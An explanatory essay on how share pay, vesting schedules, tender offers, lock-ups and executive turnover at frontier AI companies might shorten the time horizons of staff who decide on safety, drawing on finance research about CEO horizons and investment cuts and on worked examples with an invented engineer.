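# Share pay, early cash-outs and staff turnover at frontier AI companies: do they shorten the time horizons of the people who decide on safety?

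## How staff at AI companies are paid in shares, and why it might matter for safety

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. People inside these companies decide how much to spend on safety, how many researchers look for ways a model could go wrong, how long testers get with it, and whether to hold back a release. The companies pay those people partly in shares or rights to shares, and the sums can be very large. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the gross value of the shares behind its staff's options and stock units at about $232.5 billion at that price, or some $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Individual holdings vary widely, and the figures don't subtract tax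 or what option holders must pay for their shares.

In principle, paying staff in shares should make them careful. A disaster in five years would wipe out much of the shares' value, and with it much of the staff's wealth. But this deters only people who will still own the shares then. A person's horizon is how far ahead a decision's consequences still affect them. Someone with a short horizon may give up a larger long-run gain for a smaller, earlier one, which economists call short-termism or myopia. The worry about AI companies is that staff who leave quickly or sell their shares early have short horizons when they decide about safety.

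### From grant to cash

Ines, an invented engineer, joins a private AI company that grants her 4,000 restricted stock units. Each unit is a promise to deliver one share once she has met stated conditions. Shares are worth $100 each at the time, so the grant looks like $400,000, but she owns none of the shares on her first day.

Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own her shares, usually over four years. Under the standard schedule in Carta's *Restricted stock units (RSU)*, she gets nothing for the first 12 months, a period called the cliff, then a quarter of the grant, then the rest monthly or quarterly over the next three years. If Ines resigns in month eleven, she leaves with no shares. By staying another month, she would have 1,000 shares, and she would gain another 250 every quarter after that.

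Employers use the vesting schedule to keep staff. Tech start-ups have relied on the cliff to retain employees for decades, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). Competition for AI researchers has weakened it. OpenAI halved its cliff to six months and then dropped it (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Anthropic's cliff is six months, according to a researcher who resigned after four months with nothing vested (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*).

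Many private companies use "double-trigger" units, which vest only after the employee has served the required time and the company has had a liquidity event, meaning one that lets shareholders turn shares into cash, such as a stock market listing or a takeover. Companies add the second condition because staff owe tax when they receive the shares, and at a private company they may be unable to sell some of them to pay it, as the law firm Goodwin (2023) explains. "Single-trigger" units vest on time alone, so their holders own the shares outright and can sell as soon as the company arranges a sale to private investors. Carta's *Single-trigger vs. double-trigger RSU* describes this setup as more common at late-stage private companies. The difference matters considerably for a person's time horizon, because double-trigger units normally tie the holder to the company until it lists, however many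 years that takes.

Ines has single-trigger units. Other staff hold options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant. According to EconoTimes, options covered about 1.77 billion shares at Anthropic's listing, and restricted stock units covered about 1.03 billion.

Her first chance to sell comes after two years, in a tender offer, an organised sale in which shareholders may sell at a fixed price to investors or to the company itself. In the United States the offer must normally stay open for at least 20 business days. In April 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, cut that minimum to 10 for private companies that buy back their own shares for cash, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

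Private companies have wide freedom over who may take part. *Tender Offers*, a guide from another law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, describes typical terms. Current employees often need at least two years' service, and a common limit on sales is 20% of their vested shares. The limit is meant to leave staff with enough shares to want to stay and raise the company's value. Ines has 2,000 vested shares, so she may sell 400. Investors have just paid $160 each for preferred shares, which carry extra rights. Ines has common shares, which usually sell for 5% to 20% less, and she gets $150 each, or $60,000 in total before tax.

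At the end of her fourth year, the company lists at $200 a share. All of her units have vested, and she holds 3,600 shares. She still cannot sell them freely, because a lock-up stops insiders from selling for a period after the listing. Lock-ups traditionally lasted 180 days, almost without exception. Cooley (2025) gives two reasons for them: a rush of insider sales could push the price down, and buyers who see insiders hurrying to sell may suspect that the insiders have little confidence in the company.

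The big listings of 2026 have released shares for sale in stages. SpaceX's schedule runs to the middle of 2027 (The Standard, *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*). Anthropic's filing allowed non-founder staff to sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up securities on the first trading day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*). Another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*).

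Suppose Ines's company copies those terms and the share price stays at $200. She can sell 360 shares on the first day for $72,000, 1,260 after the annual results for $252,000, and the remaining 1,980 later.

She may well want to sell for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having most of her wealth in one company. Staff at the chip maker Cerebras who kept their shares after its 2026 listing had lost a good deal within six months, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

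### The argument

The case that share pay can work against safety has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Spending on safety costs money now.
2. Its benefit comes later, as a loss that does not happen.
3. People who will have left or sold their shares by then bear little of that loss.
4. So they spend too little on safety.

"Too little" here means less than an owner who kept every share would choose. Society might want more safety spending than even that owner would, because an AI accident could hurt people who own no shares. But that gap exists whether or not staff sell, and the argument is only about what selling and leaving add to it.

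Leaving also differs from selling, because employees who leave still have money at stake in the company until they sell their shares. If Ines resigns after two years, she forfeits the unvested half of her grant but keeps the 2,000 shares that have vested, and a later disaster would still cost her money on every one she has not sold. Leavers sometimes get a better opportunity to sell than current staff, though. When companies include former employees in a tender offer, they typically let them sell up to 100% of their holdings, as Gunderson Dettmer notes, because it is convenient to have fewer outside shareholders.

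Under the third premise, someone who sells a fraction *s* of their shares before a loss arrives bears only (1 − *s*) of it, so a person who sells a quarter bears three quarters of the loss. Only shares sold after the person makes the decision count towards *s*. For a decision Ines makes at the listing, *s* therefore excludes the 400 shares she sold in the tender offer two years earlier. That sale reduced her stake in both the costs and the benefits of safety work, so it did not bias her for or against it.

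Suppose Ines is in charge of a release the week before the listing, when she holds 3,600 shares worth $720,000. She could insist on three more months of testing. Everyone would see the revenue lost to the delay, and the share price would fall 2% straight away. But the testing would remove a 5% chance of an accident four years later that would destroy 60% of the company's value, which is an expected loss of 3%. Ignoring interest rates, the testing is worth doing, because an owner who never sells would accept a 2% loss to avoid an expected loss of 3%.

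| Ines's plan | Cost of testing to her | Expected loss she avoids | Net result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every share | $14,400 | $21,600 | +$7,200 |
| Sell 45% before the accident could happen | $14,400 | $11,880 | −$2,520 |
| Sell everything before the accident could happen | $14,400 | $0 | −$14,400 |

The cost stays the same however many shares she sells, because the delay lowers both the price she sells at and the value of the shares she keeps. The benefit shrinks with each share she sells. With these figures, the testing loses her money once she plans to sell more than a third of her holding. The 45% in the table is the sum of the 10% and the 35% that Anthropic-style terms would let her sell within months of the listing.

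Those terms cap *s* in the early months, and actual sales may be well below the cap. About 315 million of Anthropic's staff shares became eligible for sale on its first trading day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell at the time how many of them staff had sold. Vesting also limits *s*, since employees cannot sell shares that have not vested. Finance researchers therefore measure how long companies defer pay, which they call pay duration.

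### When buyers see the risk

There is a hidden assumption in the table: when the company skips the testing, buyers take nothing off the price for the extra risk.

Suppose instead that buyers know about the skipped tests and judge the danger correctly. They take the expected 3% loss off the price and pay $194 a share. If the company had done the testing, they would have paid $196, which is $200 less the 2% cost of the delay. Skipping the tests therefore leaves Ines $2 a share worse off on the shares she sells and, on average, $2 a share worse off on those she keeps. Across 3,600 shares that comes to $7,200, the same amount that skipping the tests would cost an owner who never sells. She bears the loss on the shares she sells at the time of sale, years before any accident, so selling early has not shortened her horizon.

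So early selling shortens the horizon only when the price leaves out the risk. In most real cases, the price probably reflects part of it. Let *m* be the portion of the extra expected loss that buyers take off the price when a company skimps on safety. The seller then bears (1 − *s*) + *sm* of that loss. When *m* is 0 this is the original formula, and when *m* is 1 the seller bears the whole loss. If Ines plans to sell 45%, testing is in her financial interest again once *m* passes about 0.26. With these numbers, buyers don't need to judge the risk perfectly to give her a reason to test, but for a person who plans to sell everything, the *m* required rises to two thirds.

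Buyers' discount gives Ines a financial reason to run the tests only if it depends on whether she runs them. If buyers take 3% off every AI company's shares because they know AI is dangerous, she bears that discount either way. The delay would cost her another 2%, so skipping the tests still pays if she plans to sell 45% of her shares. Tying the discount to her decision is hard for buyers, because a company's accounts show the costs of safety work but not the accidents it prevented.

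The evidence about what buyers can see is thin. The general danger is well publicised. The Anthropic researcher who left before his shares vested wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Axios reported that his post had more than 115 million views. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's prospectus mentioned existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity) only briefly. He also thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's reading, and investors have other sources. But if he is right, the document that every buyer receives contains little of the information that would let the share price respond to the danger.

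Tender offers look worse in this respect. Companies usually base the price on the latest funding round, and the discount on common shares reflects their weaker rights and tax considerations, according to Gunderson Dettmer. The price could easily fail to reflect a safety decision made since that round. But the investors who buy in a tender offer may know the company far better than the public does. Heavy sales by insiders may also look like a warning, though buyers cannot learn much from them because the sales look the same whether staff expect a disaster or want to buy a house.

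### What else a person has at stake

Ines's table counts only money from shares. She has other reasons to care how things turn out, and any of them might outweigh $7,200.

An employee who holds shares could herself die in a bad enough AI accident. Do people who think AI might kill them still let a shareholding sway them? Future employers will also judge her record, which gives her an incentive to act well now that economists call career concerns. Do those employers reward caution or shipping the product?

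A company's mission may also motivate its staff. Many say they joined for reasons other than pay, and some companies write a purpose into their legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. Does such a commitment change what people do when it costs them money?

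Founders also have control of the company to consider, and they don't necessarily lose it when they sell shares. The filing describes a single special share, held through a company that Anthropic's co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters but no claim on profits. Founders who can sell their ordinary shares and still run the company might be more careful, because they expect to be in charge when the consequences arrive, or less careful, because less of their own money is at risk.

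## Departing chief executives and research spending

Nobody outside an AI company can see how much safety work a manager skipped because she was about to leave. Research and development (R&D) has been easier for economists to study. Like safety work, it costs money now and brings benefits later, but listed American companies report what they spend on it. Many chief executives can also foresee when they will leave, because they retire. If short horizons cause underspending, R&D spending should fall in a chief executive's last years.

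### The classic test

In *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, Dechow and Sloan (1991) examined whether companies in R&D-intensive industries increased research spending more slowly in a chief executive's final years than at other times.

The temptation they had in mind comes from accounting. A company normally deducts R&D from profit in the year it spends the money, but spreads the cost of a factory over the factory's life. Cutting a dollar of research therefore raises this year's profit by far more than cutting a dollar of construction.

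Suppose a chief executive who retires in December earns a bonus of 1% of the year's profit. Cancelling a $10 million research project raises profit by $10 million and his bonus by $100,000. The project would have brought in $15 million after he left, so shareholders lose $5 million. If he owns 2% of the company and keeps his shares, his share of that loss is $100,000, the same as his gain on the bonus. If he owns more than 2%, he loses money by cancelling the project.

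Consistent with this explanation, Dechow and Sloan found that chief executives spent less on R&D in their final years and that share ownership softened the cuts. They found no evidence that the cuts were associated with poor company performance, and no matching fall in capital spending, such as spending on factories. Safety work at an AI company counts as R&D rather than capital spending here, since much of its cost is salaries.

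The ownership result is the most relevant to share pay because it suggests that people who hold shares look further ahead. But it is weaker evidence than the example makes it seem, because the shareholdings were not assigned at random. An executive with a large stake may have built the company and care about it for reasons other than the shares.

### Do the cuts really happen?

Other researchers soon disputed both whether R&D falls before a chief executive leaves and why. According to Ramanan and Gong's summary in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) found that R&D before a retirement merely followed a general decline in the company's results, and that the same forces probably drove both. A struggling company cuts research and also loses its chief executive, so the two coincide even if he never thinks about his leaving date.

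In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Gibbons and Murphy (1992) found that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years. They had expected cuts and called the result surprising.

*Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs* (Cazier, 2011) offers a reason for the conflicting findings. Most of the evidence for cuts came from comparing different executives at different companies. Suppose a biotechnology company spends 15% of its sales on research under a chief executive aged 48, and a steelmaker spends 1% under one aged 63. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that executives near retirement spend less, even though neither has cut anything. Companies that do a lot of research tend to hire chief executives with more of their careers ahead of them, as *The CEO career horizon problem* (Lammertink, 2022) explains in discussing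 Cazier's work. When Cazier followed the same executives over time, across the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index, the apparent cuts disappeared.

In Lammertink's master's thesis on 290 large American companies from 2010 to 2020, the result depended on the method. Comparisons between companies gave some support to the usual theory that chief executives cut R&D as they near retirement. Comparisons of each chief executive with his or her own earlier years suggested that R&D rises instead.

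Following one person is the better design because it removes the difference between the steelmaker and the biotechnology company. But everyone gets a year closer to retirement every year, so a general rise in research budgets will look like an effect of approaching retirement. Ideally, researchers would study an event that suddenly shortens one executive's horizon for reasons unrelated to the business.

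### When bad news shortens a career

Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2021), in *Reductions in CEO career horizons and corporate policies*, studied chief executives who fell seriously ill in office, or whose close relatives fell seriously ill or died. A company's finances did not predict these events, and the executives affected tended to leave sooner.

In the 2019 draft, Aktas and colleagues found 82 events at American companies between 1992 and 2015 and kept the 60 in which the same person was in charge before and after. They paired each company with a similar one whose chief executive had suffered no such shock, and compared how the two changed from three years before the event to three years after.

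R&D fell by about 0.7% of the company's total assets relative to the comparison group, a cut of nearly a quarter from the average of 3.1%. Spending on buildings and equipment fell by about 1.7% of assets, from an average of 6.5%. This is better evidence than the retirement studies that a shorter horizon reduces long-term spending. But 60 cases is not many, and grief or illness could change how someone runs a company regardless of when they expect to leave.

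But the companies' return on assets rose afterwards, and their share performance over a year improved by 10% to 12%. Aktas and colleagues found no sign that the executives were manipulating the accounts, and concluded that they had become more efficient. A chief executive who expects to leave soon has less reason to protect a pet project.

This result offers only limited reassurance about safety, because the comparison covers at most three years and research can take longer than that to produce returns. An AI company that stopped testing its models carefully would also report higher profits, and its shares might do well until an accident happened. Good results over three years therefore don't show whether a company cut wasteful spending or spending that protected it against a rare but serious loss.

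Boards can see a retirement coming and adjust pay in advance, but they can't do this for a diagnosis they haven't heard of. This may explain why a sudden shock led to cuts when an approaching retirement, in Cazier's data, did not. *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* (Liu and Liu, 2020) describes earlier work by Cheng, who found that as retirement approached, boards tied executives' option grants more closely to changes in R&D.

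Liu and Liu's own results support the same conclusion. In American companies between 1998 and 2011, they found no average fall in R&D in the two years before retirement. Cuts were more likely where directors had served for a long time and where the chief executive was powerful, for instance because most directors had joined after he took office. A larger share of independent directors made no clear difference. So departing chief executives may be tempted to cut research, but an attentive board may usually stop them.

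All these studies measure investment that should earn the company money. Spending on corporate social responsibility is arguably closer to safety, since outsiders get much of the benefit. *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon* (2024) reports that companies whose insiders have longer horizons perform better on social responsibility. As evidence that the link is causal, the paper uses events that shorten managers' careers. It also uses court decisions rejecting "inevitable disclosure", a doctrine that lets an employer stop someone from joining a rival where they could hardly avoid using the employer's secrets. Those decisions make it easier to leave for a competitor, as senior AI staff often do.

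### Who has left the AI companies

The table lists some prominent departures since 2023. It favours famous people, who have often been in their jobs for a long time.

| Date | Person and role | Company left | Time there | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, senior researcher | Google | 10 years | Independent, to speak about AI's dangers |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist | OpenAI | 8 years | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
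| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment | OpenAI | 3 years | Anthropic |
| Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic, co-founder | xAI | About 1 year | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder | OpenAI | 8 years | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | Mira Murati, chief technology officer | OpenAI | 6 years | Founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| February 2025 | John Schulman, researcher | Anthropic | 6 months | Thinking Machines Lab |
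| May 2025 | Joelle Pineau, head of AI research | Meta | 8 years | Cohere |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin, co-founder | xAI | 2 years | Founded an investment firm |
| November 2025 (announced) | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist | Meta | 12 years | Founded an AI start-up |
| Early 2026 | David Silver, senior researcher | Google DeepMind | Over 10 years | Founded Ineffable Intelligence |
| July 2026 | Fidji Simo, head of AGI deployment | OpenAI | About 1 year | Stepped down for health reasons |
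| August 2026 | Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer | OpenAI | 8 years | Leaving to "start something new" |

OpenAI lost many more people in 2026 than the table shows. 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese news report, counted at least 11 departures of senior executives and project leaders between April and mid-July. Three of them had run Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and went to Meta. Lightcap left in August after eight years, according to Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap*.

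Some of the shortest stays at OpenAI were in sales. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after nine months, and Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas, resigned a week later, after five months (The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*). Anthropic's leadership has been much steadier, with all seven co-founders still there in November 2026.

Nine of the 13 departures in the table were to another AI company, existing or new. Only Hinton, who was 75, closely resembles the retiring executives in the finance studies, and he left so that he could warn people about the technology.

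### How well the comparison holds

A retiring chief executive knows the departure date in advance, and that seems to affect investment. In a study by Xu of chief executives on fixed-term contracts, described in the magazine strategy+business, investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year of the contract and by another 9% in the last. AI leaders' exits look sudden by comparison. But a leader's decisions depend on when she expects to leave, and she may have been planning her exit for months before anyone else knew.

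She may also have expected a short stay from the day she joined. If recruiters call every week and colleagues keep leaving, a new head of research might reasonably plan to stay two or three years. Her horizon would then be short throughout, so Cazier's method of following the same person would show no change as her departure approached. Comparing her with someone at a steadier company would bring back the steelmaker problem, since cautious companies may attract people who stay.

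High turnover could reduce long-term spending even if nobody thinks about leaving. *CEO Investment Cycles*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, describes a study in which companies' annual investment rate was about 6 percentage points lower in a chief executive's first three years than later on, against a median of 24%. This is the reverse of the retirement pattern. A company that keeps replacing its leaders would spend more of its time in those low-investment early years. The finding concerns ordinary investment, though, and a new head of safety might well start by spending more.

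The next job makes a bigger difference. Even retired chief executives benefit from a good record. *What Happens to CEOs After They Retire?* (Brickley, Coles and Linck, 1998) found that those whose companies had performed well were more likely to get board seats afterwards. Most of the AI leaders in the table had long careers ahead of them, so their records should matter more to them. Whether that favours caution depends on what the next employer or investor rewards.

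A chief executive who plans to leave and found a rival has little reason to build up her present employer's long-run strength, and might even gain if it stumbled. But a serious accident there would probably hurt her new company too, by prompting new regulation or frightening investors. She therefore has more reason to care about preventing disasters than about ordinary research, whose benefits would go to a competitor.

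Causation may also run the other way, as Murphy and Zimmerman suspected in the older cases. In 2026 OpenAI shut down or cut back work on video generation, hardware and AI for science and concentrated on business customers. 凤凰网 reported that this change of priorities came before the leaders' departures and led to them. Simo helped to carry out the change and left after about a year, but she left for health reasons, so the episode is little evidence of whether she had a short horizon when she made the cuts.

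Two other exits at OpenAI followed the same order. Its data centre chief left in August as the company prepared for a listing planned for 2027 (Hess, *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, 2026). By then OpenAI had divided most of his job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July during a wider leadership shake-up (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). An executive in charge of both research and safety was reportedly to take over his role (Chen, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). People may leave because their company has lost interest in their work, as critics said happened with the Superalignment team in 2024. In that case turnover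 is a result of low safety spending rather than a cause.

The finance studies also don't match the situation at the leading AI companies well, because they are about chief executives, who control the whole budget, and the chief executives of these companies have mostly stayed. Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 after the board removed him. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021, and Demis Hassabis has led Google DeepMind since Google formed it in 2023. If departures shorten horizons at these companies, they do so mainly among people one level below the chief executive, who can argue for safety work but can't always approve it.

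A departing chief executive may still own a large part of the old company. Dechow and Sloan's result suggests that this should limit cuts to research spending, but only if the executive keeps the shares. In Ramanan and Gong's mathematical model, a chief executive owns the entire company and sells it when he retires. He can announce good news about unfinished research and hold back the bad, because the truth will emerge after he has gone. Buyers expect this, and R&D falls before he retires even though he owns the whole company.

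The paper's example is the drug maker Eli Lilly, which announced details of six drugs it planned to launch late in 2007, shortly before its chief executive, Sidney Taurel, retired. R&D fell from 20.75% of revenue in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007, then rose to 21.13% under his successor. One company is weak evidence, but a departing AI leader could do something similar by publicising the safety tests that went well and keeping quiet about the rest.

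For someone like Ines, who keeps her vested shares when she resigns, when she sells therefore matters more than when she leaves. Forfeiting her unvested shares reduces her financial stake in both the cost and the benefit of an extra safety test, so it doesn't turn her against the test. But the prestige of a quick launch may now matter more to her.

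## Investment cuts when executives' shares vest

If selling shares shortens a person's horizon, companies should cut long-term spending when their executives are about to sell. Researchers can't test this by checking whether companies with short-term pay invest less, because boards choose pay to suit the business. A biotechnology company's board will probably want its chief executive's shares to vest slowly, but the company would spend more on research than a steelmaker however quickly they vested.

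Executives' actual sales are no better a guide. A chief executive who privately learns that a product is failing may sell shares and also cancel the factory that would have made it, in which case the bad news causes both the sale and the cut. Executives also make some sales they didn't foresee, after a divorce for example, and those can't have influenced earlier decisions.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used vesting dates instead. A board that grants shares in 2005 to vest in the spring of 2009 can hardly know what the company's prospects will be in that quarter. But the chief executive knows the date well in advance and tends to sell some shares when it arrives. Vesting brings a tax bill, and executives with most of their wealth in one company usually want to diversify. Many must also keep a minimum holding of vested shares, so each new batch lets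 them sell some and still meet the minimum.

### What happened to investment

The study covered 2,043 listed American companies, excluding banks and utilities, in the financial years 2007 to 2010. For each quarter, it estimated the value of the shares and options due to vest for the chief executive. Each option counted as a fraction of a share, based on how much its value changes when the share price moves by a dollar. If 20,000 shares vest along with 50,000 options that each gain 70 cents when the share price rises by a dollar, the options count as 35,000 shares. At $20 a share, the combined 55,000 shares come to $1.1 million. A chief executive who pushes the price up by 5% before selling gains up to $55,000.

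Edmans and colleagues compared each company with itself in other quarters, so differences between steelmakers and biotechnology companies cannot explain the result. When more equity vested, spending on R&D, buildings and equipment grew more slowly. An extra $2.3 million of vesting equity (one standard deviation) reduced that growth by 0.2% of the company's assets at an annual rate. For the median company, with assets of $856 million, this means about $1.8 million less investment a year.

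R&D is the kind of investment most like safety work, and the estimates imply that it accounts for only about a quarter of the fall, or roughly $0.5 million. But many companies in the sample reported no R&D, and the study counted them as spending nothing, which lowers the average. The effect could be larger at companies that do a lot of research.

The link was also much weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. This makes sense, because a manager can more easily slow hiring than lay off a research team. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a safety team that stops growing while the rest of the company expands.

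Cutting investment raises profit, but the chief executive benefits most if investors hear about the higher profit before he sells. In quarters with more vesting, stock analysts raised their profit forecasts and companies released more good news about coming results. An extra standard deviation of vesting equity made companies 4 percentage points more likely to beat the analysts' average forecast by up to one cent a share, compared with a normal rate of 11.1%. They were no more likely to beat it by a wider margin. A wide margin would have meant the chief executive had sold before investors knew how good the profits were, while missing the forecast would have hurt the share price and his reputation.

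Chief executives sold an average of about $958,000 of shares in the 20 trading days after good news of this kind. The news lifted the price by 2.5%, which made those sales worth about $24,000 more. Although that seems a small reward for distorting a company's investment, Edmans and colleagues point out that people have broken insider trading laws for similar sums.

### An accounting rule that brought vesting forward

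These results depend on vesting dates being unrelated to a company's prospects at the time. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), Ladika and Sautner studied an event that moved the dates for a reason that had nothing to do with any one company's plans.

For years, American companies could leave the cost of share options out of their reported profits. FAS 123-R, a rule adopted in December 2004, required them to deduct it. The rule also covered options already granted but not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on these options by letting them vest early, before the rule took effect, and 723 did so. Their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

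The companies that chose to do this may have differed from the rest, but their deadlines were close to random. The rule applied from the first financial year that began after June 15, 2005. A company whose year ended on June 30 had to act by that date in 2005, while one whose year ended on May 31 had until May 31, 2006. Most companies had set their financial years long before the rule (Ladika and Sautner, 2014 draft). If early vesting caused investment cuts, companies should have made them around their own deadlines.

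In the study, investment fell by $14 million at the median company that brought vesting forward, and chief executives whose horizons shortened more made bigger cuts. Profits then rose and the companies beat forecasts more often. Over the next year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

The $14 million is much larger than the $1.8 million in the other study. The companies may have differed in size, but the change in incentives was also far greater. In an ordinary quarter, a chief executive still has many unvested shares that would lose value if he damaged the company. Early vesting removed most of that restraint at once.

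It also made leaving cheaper. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that the rate of voluntary departures among these chief executives rose from 5% to 21%. Some may have cut investment because they planned to leave rather than because they planned to sell, and it is hard to separate the two using the accounting change. The change also shows only how early vesting affected companies willing to consider it. Boards that would never have agreed to early vesting might also have stopped the investment cuts.

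But unvested shares don't always make people more careful. Laux shows in a theoretical paper, discussed by Edmans and colleagues, that executives may chase short-term results to avoid being fired and losing their unvested shares. An AI researcher with millions of dollars still to vest might keep quiet about a risky release for the same reason.

### Did the cuts do any harm?

A smaller budget may be better, as it seemed to be at the companies whose chief executives experienced illness or bereavement. An approaching share sale could also make executives more disciplined about spending.

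Edmans and colleagues found little evidence that the cuts were efficient, though they could not rule out that some were. If chief executives were running their companies more efficiently, other costs should have fallen relative to sales, but they didn't. Investment partly recovered over the next three quarters, which suggests that companies had postponed worthwhile projects rather than scrapped bad ones. The cuts were concentrated in companies with few large shareholders, the investors with the strongest reasons to look beyond one quarter's profit. On one of two broad measures of investment, they were also concentrated among older chief executives, who have less of a career left to protect.

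The recovery is less reassuring for safety than for ordinary investment. A factory that opens six months late still makes most of the goods it would have made, but if an AI company postpones a safety test until after it releases the model, the test can't prevent any harm the model has already done.

*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) examines share buybacks and acquisitions to test whether short-term incentives destroy value. Both can raise the share price quickly, and later returns give some idea of whether they were wise. If a company buys back shares and the price then lags the market, the shareholders who stayed have overpaid the ones who left.

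The study used monthly data from 2006 to 2015. An extra standard deviation of vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback by 1.2 percentage points, from a normal rate of 24.5%, and the chance of announcing an acquisition by 0.2 points, from 5.7%. Shareholders' returns were then 0.44% lower in each of the two years after a buyback, and about 0.25% lower in each of the two years after an acquisition. Companies also later wrote off more of what they had paid for their acquisitions.

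One of the paper's examples closely matches the worry about AI safety. In June 2012 the software company Bazaarvoice bought its main competitor, PowerReviews. Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued on competition grounds and forced Bazaarvoice to sell PowerReviews, and the shares fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the purchase would eliminate their primary competitor, but no analyst's report after the announcement had mentioned the legal risk. It is unclear whether the executives expected a lawsuit, but the share price had reflected little or none of that risk, so people who sold early avoided the loss.

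### A challenge to the buyback result

Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases*, offer another explanation for why buybacks and vesting coincide. Many companies bar insiders from trading and suspend their own buybacks in the weeks before quarterly results, then allow both again soon afterwards. Boards tend to grant chief executives shares in the ten days after results, and those shares vest on anniversaries of the grant. Vesting, share sales and buybacks therefore fall in the same months, even if nobody is trying to manipulate the price.

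Dittmann and colleagues studied 2,377 companies from 2006 to 2019 and found that the link between vesting and buybacks disappeared once they accounted for this calendar. Companies were less likely to buy back shares in months when the chief executive sold. The 2022 paper had found that chief executives sold more just after announcing a buyback than just before, but Dittmann and colleagues found no such difference when the announcement did not follow a trading ban. When a chief executive sold shares during the first year of a buyback programme, the company's shares did better than expected over the next four years.

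This seriously weakens the evidence on buybacks, but it weakens the evidence on investment less. The bunching occurs in certain months within a quarter, whereas the investment study compared whole quarters and adjusted for seasonal patterns shared by all companies. Its results could still be biased if companies' own budget cycles matched their grant anniversaries. But that would not explain Ladika and Sautner's results, because an accounting deadline had moved the vesting dates.

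### Why the effects may be small

Even at face value, most of these effects are small, but the executives were selling only a small part of what they owned. In the investment study, the average chief executive sold about $0.9 million of shares a quarter, while the median one held about $13 million of vested equity. Ines could sell 45% of her holding within months of her company's listing. If incentives depend on the fraction a person expects to sell, she would have a much stronger reason to favour the short term than a typical chief executive in the study. But she would have much less power to act on it, because she doesn't set the company's budget.

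Cash bonuses may have the same problem. Researchers found that bonuses tied to short-term profits discourage long-term investment, and they recommended paying managers in equity (EPoS Economic Research Centre, 2025). Shares can make people look further ahead than annual bonuses do, provided they can't sell the shares too soon.

### From vesting dates to sale dates

These studies all cover executives of listed companies, who can usually sell soon after their shares vest. Executives at a private AI company may be unable to sell vested shares until the next tender offer.

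In the model in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, a chief executive's incentive to raise this quarter's share price depends on the value of the shares he expects to sell this quarter. Vesting matters because it predicts these share sales. In the data, a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity was associated with $140,000 more in share sales during the same quarter, or 16% of the average.

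At Ines's company, vesting doesn't predict sales in this way. When 250 of her units vest in month 15, she can't sell the shares, so that month's share price makes no difference to her. If she expects a tender offer in month 24, her short-term incentive comes from the 400 shares she will be allowed to sell then. A study of vesting dates at her company could find no effect even if everyone cut corners before each tender offer. Double-trigger units usually vest at the listing, but the lock-up still delays their sale.

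A private AI company has no quarterly forecast to beat, and its investors are likely to care more about growth and the quality of its models than about this year's profit. Cutting research would therefore do little for the share price, but launching a new model early might raise it. Companies usually base the tender price on the latest funding round, so the temptation to launch early may be strongest in the weeks before investors agree the terms of that round, well before staff can sell their shares.

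Suppose Ines can skip testing to rush out a model just before the funding round. The launch raises the tender price by 5%, but that gain later fades, and the skipped testing permanently lowers the company's value by 1%. At $150 a share, she gains $3,000 on the 400 shares she sells and loses $5,400 on her other 3,600 shares and unvested units, so rushing costs her $2,400. If the company let her sell all 2,000 of her vested shares, she would gain $15,000 and lose only $3,000. A sale limit meant to keep staff motivated can therefore also remove a reason to rush.

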